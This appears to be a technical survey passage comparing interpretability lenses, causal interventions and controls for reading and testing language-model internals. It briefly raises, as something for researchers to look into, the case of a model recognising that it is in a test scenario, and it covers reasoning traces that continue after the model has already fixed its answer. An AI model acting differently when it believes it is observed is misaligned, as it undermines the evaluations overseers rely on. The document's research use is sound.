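Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model needs an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Examples included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, misspelt words and the planned rhyme in a poem. A lens succeeded if the concept was among its top $k$ tokens in any layer, and the score combined results across values of $k$.

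The J-lens did best on all six tests. It beat the logit lens modestly on factual questions and on passages that hint at an unnamed concept, and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on the passages and poems. In those two tests, the researchers read the stream just before a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token was likely to show little else.

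They also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the stream and measured how much the model's output changed. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. In a second test, they swapped the amounts of two concepts, so a stream with 3 units of "Mars" and none of "Saturn" would end up with none of "Mars" and 3 of "Saturn". In all three sizes of Claude they tried, the model's answer switched to match the new concept more often with J-lens directions than with the others.

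The tuned lens, however, was the most accurate at predicting the next token at every depth. The J-lens was the least accurate, with a higher KL divergence than the uncorrected logit lens through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the directions that best predict an output need not be the ones the model uses to compute it. The interventions support this view, although Gurnee and colleagues also designed the lens, the prompts and the measures. Every intermediate concept in the comparison was a single token, which suits a lens that can show only single tokens. The J-lens displayed "blackmail" as the fragments "black" and "ext", for instance, and "photosynthesis" as "phot".

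Even the Jacobian lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model. In the middle layers, the logit lens recovered much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, and in the last few layers all three lenses agreed. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens very useful in practice.

### Why derivatives and regression can differ

One might expect the J-lens and a map fitted by regression to be nearly the same, since both are straight-line approximations to the rest of the model. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when they coincide. If the states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of the best straight line through its values:

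$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The function $f(h) = h^3$ has the derivative $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1, but the slope of the best-fitting line is 0.6.

The J-lens has two sources of error: residual streams aren't Gaussian, and later layers aren't linear. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink at layers closer to the output. This would help explain why the J-lens fails in early layers, where a single linear map has to approximate too much of the model.

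Their result also weakens the contrast between the two lenses. When the Gaussian condition roughly holds, $J_\ell$ is itself close to a regression, so the objection that a map can supply later computation applies to it too. The lenses would still differ, because the J-lens has no constant term, covers later positions as well as the next token, and holds the rest of the prompt fixed. The last difference may matter most. If texts that mention France often mention wine elsewhere, a regression may link the "France" direction to "wine" for that reason alone. A derivative avoids this error because a small change to "France" at one position leaves the earlier words unchanged.

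### The R-lens and the J++ lens

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes several follow-ups to the J-lens. Two of them mainly try to make the readings less noisy.

*R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) attributes part of the noise to errors that build up as derivatives pass back through many layers. The R-lens replaces some derivatives with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes AttnLRP. For example, normalisation divides a vector by its size, and the R-lens treats that size as a constant. Making a vector longer doesn't change its normalised version, so the true derivative in the vector's own direction is zero, even when that direction contains the information of interest. Holding the size constant makes this derivative nonzero, which preserves the information.

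In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but it did better on all the others, by a margin that grew with model size. In nearly all the models, removing R-lens directions lowered accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing J-lens directions did.

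These results are evidence that early layers contain readable concepts that the J-lens misses. They don't establish that the model has begun to answer the question by layer 2, because "sushi" and "Japan" occur together so often that the embedding of one may already resemble the other.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, observe that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their J++ lens groups similar states in each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it revealed intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present the work as preliminary. The learned weights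 and the filter also give researchers more choices, so tests on new models and prompts will be especially important.

Yan and colleagues improved the J-lens in a similar way. They found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives. Using only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the largest derivatives made the lens significantly better at finding intermediate concepts.

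### A replication that favoured the logit lens

A small independent replication on GPT-2 seems to contradict the results from Claude. It used 60 prompts to measure how highly each lens ranked the model's final prediction. The logit lens did better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and the two nearly tied in the remaining layer. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens typically ranked the predicted token in the thousands, while the logit lens never ranked it below 43rd.

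Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so the replication confirms their result on this point. The replication didn't test their main claim, which was about finding intermediate concepts that don't appear in the model's output.

The replication's second measure, how well the lenses predicted each of the five tokens after the current prediction, is harder to reconcile with the theory. The J-lens should have an advantage here because its average includes later positions, but in GPT-2 small it did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats. In GPT-2 medium the gap was smaller, but it grew from 5.0 nats at the first token to 7.3 at the fifth. Part of the reason may be that words like "the" and "of" make up much of any text, and a lens that shows the topics a model is ready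 to talk about would predict them poorly. Still, the result counts against describing the J-lens as a forecast of the coming words.

The model also matters, because the logit lens already works reasonably well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a correction to fix. Small models like GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, may also have fewer intermediate concepts to find, because they can do less multi-step reasoning in a single run. We can't tell from two small models in one family whether size or design is responsible.

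The amount of fitting data is a less likely cause. Raising the number of texts in the replication from 30 to 150 hardly changed the outcome, and Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text made a much bigger difference. It improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the J-lens still lost in every layer. The first tokens often have massive activations, so their derivatives may differ from those at other positions.

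Token frequency can distort this kind of comparison. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant to each token's logit, and in the replication this constant correlated at 0.66 with the log of the token's frequency. A lens can therefore score well by favouring common tokens regardless of the text. Subtracting the constant made both lenses score much worse but didn't change which one scored better.

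In one test, the replication kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in $J_\ell$, and the J-lens ranked the right token higher in seven of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of the same nine, mostly commas, spaces and other filler. It therefore helps to check the top tokens as well as the scores when comparing lenses by rank.

### What to expect from a J-lens reading

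A public review that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher was more favourable. The reviewer's team fitted a J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B with only 25 prompts and reproduced several of the original experiments. The reviewer also notes that a J-lens restricted to the current position beats the logit lens only mildly in the original tests. On that evidence, most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions rather than from correcting the coordinates.

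However, the tests may understate the value of the correction. They count a concept as found if it appears in any layer, so finding it earlier does not raise a lens's score. The logit lens works well in late layers, where many intermediate concepts are still present. Scoring each layer separately would show more clearly what the correction adds.

The reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that aren't there. Many concepts have no single-token name, and an average derivative is only a rough estimate of the direction a model uses. The reviewer therefore recommends using the lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them, which seems reasonable. If the J-lens shows "fake" while a model reads a test scenario, that is a good reason to investigate whether the model has recognised the test, but the word could also refer to something in the scenario.

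### Do layers share coordinates after all?

Belrose and colleagues' covariance measurements suggest that the form of the residual stream changes with depth, but they can't show that the meanings of directions change. In the example with variances of 4 and 1 in one layer and 1 and 4 in another, the similarity is only 0.47 even though the axes don't rotate. The first coordinate could mean "France" and the second "Paris" in both layers, with the first varying more in early layers and the second more in late layers.

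Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the meaning of directions more directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one of the numbers in the layer's intermediate vector. In a companion post, they explain that each neuron adds a single fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John who wrote one of the Gospels.

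Shone and Dunlap moved neuron outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If every layer used its own coordinates, a vector for "John" from layer 28 would mean something else, or nothing, in layer 15. This result fits the success of the logit lens in middle and late layers. It also suggests that the lens fails elsewhere partly because of missing constants and unrelated content in the residual stream, not only because the coordinates rotate between layers.

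Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens and logit-lens directions for words in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found more mixed results. In the first third of the model, the two directions for a word were nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity then rose from near zero to about 0.7 over the next fifth of the model, and approached 1 in the last few layers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the neuron result, because a layer can write "John" along a stable direction while the direction that most affects later output also depends on how the layers in between process it.

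The assumption can fail badly in less common designs such as Huginn-3.5B, a depth-recurrent transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly. It has two opening blocks, four blocks (R1 to R4) that it repeats in a cycle, and two closing blocks known as the coda. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the cycle 16 times on arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2. They decoded each state with both the logit lens and the coda lens, which passes the state through the two closing blocks before the unembedding.

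| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The logit lens gave nonsense for R4, while the coda lens gave digits. For R1, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave general words about answering. The pattern held across 100 questions. For R4, almost none of the logit lens's top five tokens could begin a number, while nearly all of the coda lens's could.

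Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 is different because its output goes back to R1 for another cycle and, after the last cycle, to the coda. The coda lens works on R4 because the coda learned to process exactly those states, whereas it never receives R1's output in normal use. The coda itself could be partly computing the digits that the lens produces, and the same doubt applies to the tuned lens.

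Huginn answered only 19 per cent of these questions correctly, and ordinary transformers don't reuse their layers, so such abrupt changes may be rare in other models. But the logit lens worked much better on the three blocks before R4, even though R4 is the repeated block closest to the output. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend checking a lens separately at every layer, since a lens that works at one layer may fail at the next.

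## Checking the three methods with interventions and controls

Attention entropy, attention rollout and the logit lens all describe a completed run of the model. To test whether something they identify affects the model's behaviour, a researcher has to change it and run the model again. Researchers also need controls, because a method may find its pattern almost anywhere, even in an untrained network.

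### Activation patching and ablation, step by step

Activation patching uses two prompts and three runs of the model, as Lincroft and colleagues explain. In the first run, the model reads a source prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and the researcher saves its internal states. In the second, the model reads a target prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", and the researcher records its prediction. The third run repeats the target prompt, but the researcher overwrites the state at one layer and position with the one saved from the source. The remaining layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

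Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 4 in the source run and −4 in the target run. If the patch raises the target run's difference to 2, it has closed 6 of the 8 points between the runs, or 75 per cent. The two prompts should differ only in the thing under study. Patching between these two prompts could locate where the model represents the country, but not where it represents the instruction to name a city, because both prompts contain that instruction.

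A successful patch shows that the patched state was sufficient to produce the source's behaviour in the target's context. A logit-lens reading of "Paris" can't show this, because later layers may not use what the lens displays. A failed patch could mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, as Lincroft and colleagues conclude, or that it was in two places at once. If two heads both carry "Italy", replacing the output of one leaves the other still supporting "Rome".

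Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. The researcher runs a prompt normally, runs it again without one head's output, and compares the predictions. The result depends on what replaces the missing output. Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is usually about 5 but rises to 5.5 when the answer is "Mary". Setting it to zero removes both the 0.5 that depends on the name and the constant 5 that later layers may rely on. Replacing it with its average over many prompts (mean ablation) removes only the part that varies.

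### Mary, John and the drink

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used both kinds of intervention to work out how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the model gave the right name (here "Mary") a higher logit than the wrong one ("John") 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

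Three late heads give "Mary" an average of 0.59 of their attention from the last position. These heads, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, find the answer and copy it, as the attention pattern suggests. But two other late heads attend to "Mary" in the same way and make the model less likely to predict it, so nobody could tell the two groups apart from an attention map.

Projecting the heads' outputs onto the vocabulary separates the name movers from the two heads that oppose them. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, calculated what each head would output if it attended only to that name, and applied the final normalisation and unembedding. For a name mover, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. For the two opposing heads, the name was in the top five 98 per cent of the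 time when they reversed the sign of the output.

The readouts have done well so far, but they explain little about why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Four earlier heads cause this by changing the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues established this by patching in the four heads' outputs from sentences with three unrelated names. The name movers then attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". An attention map of the four earlier heads would suggest that the model favours "John", because from the last position they give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John".

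The four heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has a larger effect. A logit lens would probably miss the position because it isn't a word. Rollout might correctly give "John" a high score, but it couldn't show that the repetition makes the model less likely to predict "John".

Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not explain the rise. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the heads. Still,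 someone looking only at an attention map of the name movers would have had no reason to try them.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, from 3.56 to about 3.4, because other heads took over. The small drop therefore doesn't show that the name movers hardly matter. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads, which copied "Mary" to the output much more strongly once the name movers were gone. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

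Wang and colleagues had detected the name movers' importance earlier with a narrower intervention called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names, but let the change reach the logits only through the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. The other attention heads kept their original outputs and so couldn't compensate. Path patching therefore measured what the name movers contributed directly in the normal run, while ablation measured how well the model performed without them. Explaining the original prediction requires the path patching measurement, but the ablation measurement is more useful for trying to stop the behaviour by deleting heads.

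The researchers suggest, but did not test, that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Other models show similar redundancy. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studies induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it the last time. It reports that a small network had an accuracy of about 98 per cent both without one of its strongest induction heads and with that head as the only one left in its layer. The head was enough for the task but not necessary, and an ordinary ablation would have shown only that it wasn't necessary.

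Compensation can also hide an effect that appears partway through a model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed heads that seemed to help language models tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. In a model with 410 million parameters, removing them did the most damage to the representations in the first 12 layers. By the final layers, it was mostly no worse than removing comparison heads, so a researcher who looked only there would have missed the heads' contribution.

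Even a detailed causal account can be incomplete, and checking that it matches the model's normal performance is a weak test. The full circuit for the Mary and John task has 26 heads, which by themselves achieve 87 per cent of GPT-2's logit difference. A simpler set without the backup and opposing heads comes even closer. To see whether they had missed anything, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the 26-head circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. Random removals had similar effects on both, but a targeted search found removals after which the two differed by as much as 3.09.

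### Are focused heads the important ones?

The Mary and John study began with one behaviour and looked for the heads that produce it. Other researchers have removed heads from whole models and measured general performance. Their results can be used to check whether low attention entropy identifies the heads that matter for performance.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, took a large English-to-French transformer and set the output of one head at a time to zero. Only eight of the encoder's 96 heads made a statistically significant difference to the BLEU score when removed, and for four of those eight, the score improved. The most damaging removal lowered the score by 0.53 points from 36.05. At the paper's 1 per cent significance threshold, about one head in 96 would appear significant by chance even if none had any effect, so the number of heads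 that individually matter may be smaller than eight.

Despite these results, the 88 heads may still contribute to performance. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with those with the lowest gradient-based importance scores, they could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's before performance fell noticeably. Removing more made it drop sharply. Some layers also needed several heads. Keeping only the best head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by more than 13 points.

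In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) compared how focused each attention head was with how important it was. They measured focus as the head's largest attention weight, averaged over many tokens and excluding the end-of-sentence symbol, and estimated importance with layer-wise relevance propagation. The two measures agreed reasonably well. Heads that attended to an adjacent word were among the most focused and the most important, with an average maximum weight above 0.8. In a 24-token sentence, an average that high limits a head's average entropy to about 1.1 nats out of a possible 3.2.

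The main exception was a head in the first layer that tended to attend to the rarest words in the sentence. It was by far the most important head in its layer, but its average maximum weight was low, so ranking heads by focus would have placed it near the bottom.

Voita and colleagues then removed heads by a different method, multiplying each head's output by a trainable gate and continuing training with a penalty for every open gate, so that training shut off heads the model could work without. The heads with recognisable jobs, such as attending to neighbouring words or connecting verbs to their objects, were the last to be removed. The review by Kadem and Zheng lists heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important, but Voita and colleagues' own results don't support that.

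The results from Voita and colleagues are reasonable evidence that focused heads tend to matter in translation encoders, but they probably don't extend to raw attention entropy in language models. Voita and colleagues left out the end-of-sentence symbol when measuring focus, so a head that put nearly all its weight there would not have counted as focused. In a model with attention sinks, many of the lowest-entropy heads may do very little, and removing those should cause little harm.

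The relevant computation may also be spread across too many heads for tests of single heads to detect it. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model that relied on the names in its input as a shortcut. Removing any one of its 448 heads reduced the use of the shortcut by at most 8.8 percentage points, while blocking attention from a marker token to the names in a single layer reduced it by 41.2 points. Removing the 80 heads with the largest effects also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs to 41.9 per cent, so those heads evidently did more than process names. The study sensibly compares its chosen sets with random sets of the same size, since removing any 80 heads could damage a model.

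### When the other heads may adapt

Michel and colleagues found that a model needs most of its heads, while Voita and colleagues removed 38 of 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU points. Much of the difference probably comes from training. Michel and colleagues did not retrain the remaining weights, and when they kept 20 per cent of the encoder's heads, the BLEU score fell from 36 to around 30. Voita and colleagues kept a similar share, 21 per cent, but kept training the encoder as they removed heads. The models and the ways of choosing heads also differed, which may explain some of the gap.

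Voita and colleagues observed some of this adaptation. As they pruned more heads, remaining heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to follow grammatical relations. A head that remains after pruning may therefore function differently from how it did in the original model.

They also pruned all three types of attention in an English-to-Russian model and trained new models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer:

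| Heads kept, out of 144 | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The full model scored 29.6. With 36 heads, the pruned model scored about half a point lower and the newly trained one a full point lower. The extra heads seem to have helped during training, even where they could be removed afterwards with little loss.

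Pruning heads and then training further shows how few heads a model needs, which is useful for making it smaller or faster. It is poor evidence about why the original model gave a particular answer, because the further training changes the weights that produced that answer. To test an interpretation of attention entropy or an attention map, a researcher should remove heads without retraining the model, and should look for backup heads that take over a removed head's function before concluding that the head was unimportant.

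### Agreement between two readouts

Researchers sometimes check the logit lens against another way of reading the same state. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the lens to estimate when a model has settled on an answer while still writing out its reasoning. They counted the model as committed at a step if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They compared this with whether the text had already stated the answer, and the two measures agreed on an average of only 61.9 per cent of steps. Most mismatches came after the lens's reading had stabilised, while the model was still writing.

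Li and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. The two methods agreed on 75.6 per cent of steps in the middle layers and 74.7 per cent in the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes detected a commitment and the lens did not. The lens alone detected one on 0.0 per cent of steps in the middle layers and 1.5 per cent in the final layer. They conclude that the lens is a conservative measure that rarely gives false positives.

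That conclusion depends on how often each method finds a commitment. If the lens never gave the answer a probability above 0.3 in the middle layers, it would also never find a commitment that Patchscopes missed. The two methods would still agree on every step where neither found one, which could easily be 76 per cent of steps. The same problem affects the comparison with the tuned lens, which agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2 per cent of verdicts. Reporting agreement separately for steps with and without a commitment would resolve this.

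Even perfect agreement would show only that the answer is readable from the state. Patchscopes does change the second run, but it does so to read the state, and doesn't test whether the original run used the answer it found. Li and colleagues therefore added a causal test. They took the unembedding's direction $\hat d$ for the answer token and subtracted it from the residual stream $h$:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d.$$

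They then checked whether the model's answer changed between right and wrong. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes exactly the part of the stream that points towards the answer, but they also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. If the stream has 2 units in the direction of "Paris", a strength of 1 leaves none and a strength of 10 leaves −18. Such a large push away from "Paris" could change the output even if the model had made no use of the original 2 units. Choosing the strongest of four results also exaggerates the effect. A push of the same size in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

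Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence for the main claim. If the model's answer is already fixed, the text it generates afterwards shouldn't affect that answer. They replaced the text of steps during which the lens's reading had barely moved, and accuracy changed by only −0.002. This test directly changes the later reasoning that the claim is about, and the claim could easily have failed it.

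### Using a lens to change the output

If a lens has found the direction a model uses for a concept, increasing or reducing that direction should change the output accordingly. Barez and colleagues regard this kind of intervention as an advantage of the Jacobian lens and write that the logit lens and tuned lens largely lack such uses. That seems slightly too strong, because removing logit-lens directions changed Claude's output in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, though less than removing Jacobian-lens directions did.

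A fair comparison has to measure the quality of the resulting text as well as the success of the edit. Suppose a researcher adds the direction for "coffee" while the model writes about a holiday. Adding it weakly may do nothing, and adding it very strongly may make the model write "coffee" 50 times in a row. That repetition would count as a complete success if the test checked only whether the word appeared. A better test compares lenses at strengths that leave the text equally coherent, and includes a baseline in which the researcher asks the model to mention coffee.

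Even careful edits can have side effects. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) erased a direction for "false" on 25 prompts that contained false assumptions, and three of the responses got worse. The study concludes that the Jacobian lens is more useful for reading a model than for changing it. This may not hold elsewhere, because the prompts were few and 18 of them came from one category.

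Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that simple baselines such as prompting outperformed sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's internal states into many separate features) at steering what a model writes. They didn't test the lenses, but a lens that changes the output less reliably than a one-line instruction would be a poor tool for control. It could still be a good explanation, because an instruction changes the output without showing which internal states were involved.

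Shared benchmarks may eventually make such comparisons easier. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses four tasks and five models to score how precisely methods recover the pathways or variables that cause a model's behaviour. For lenses, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends WorkspaceBench, which tests methods for reading the concepts a model is working with.

### Untrained networks

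In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 positive results. Someone who checks 144 attention heads for ten grammatical patterns runs 1,440 tests and should expect about 72 positive results by chance.

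*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a BERT with random weights. An uncorrected analysis of its responses to 300 sentences from film reviews found components that correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would remove most such results. But a probe trained on the same network's states also did better than chance, and that result is harder to dismiss because random layers scramble the input without destroying it, so the states still carry some information about which words the sentence contained.

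The paper therefore recommends repeating the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and comparing the results. If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time on the trained model, 70 per cent on the random copy and 50 per cent by guessing, training accounts for only 10 of the 30 points above chance. Researchers can also randomise one block to find out which part of the model a result depends on, or use an early checkpoint to find out which stage of training it depends on.

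All three methods would produce some familiar patterns in an untrained model. With ordinary starting weights, attention is close to even, so entropy is near its maximum. A head with broad attention in a trained model therefore may not have learned to gather information widely, whereas a sharply focused head has probably learned something. Rollout in an untrained decoder would still concentrate on the first token because of the causal mask. In an untrained model that uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, the logit lens would still return the input token in the first layers.

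Passing this control is only a minimal requirement, as the paper says, and a component that fails it can still matter. Wen and colleagues proved that pruning a large enough random transformer can yield a close approximation of any given smaller one. The remaining weights keep their random values, so pruning determines what the model computes only by selecting which weights to keep. Such a model could look untrained when examined one head or one matrix at a time, even though it worked.

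### Common words

The logit lens also needs a control for word frequency, because a lens can score well by listing common tokens regardless of the prompt. The stripped-down Jacobian lens in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* did this, and its remaining entries belonged to two coordinates with massive activations.

A simple check is to compare each lens reading with the lens's average probabilities over many unrelated prompts at the same layer. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 after "The capital of France is" and an average of 0.0001 on unrelated prompts, the prompt has made it 200 times as likely. If "the" has 0.05 in both cases, the prompt hasn't made it more likely, even though its probability is higher than that of "Paris". The comparison can't show that the model uses "Paris" to reach its answer, but it helps researchers choose which directions to patch or remove.
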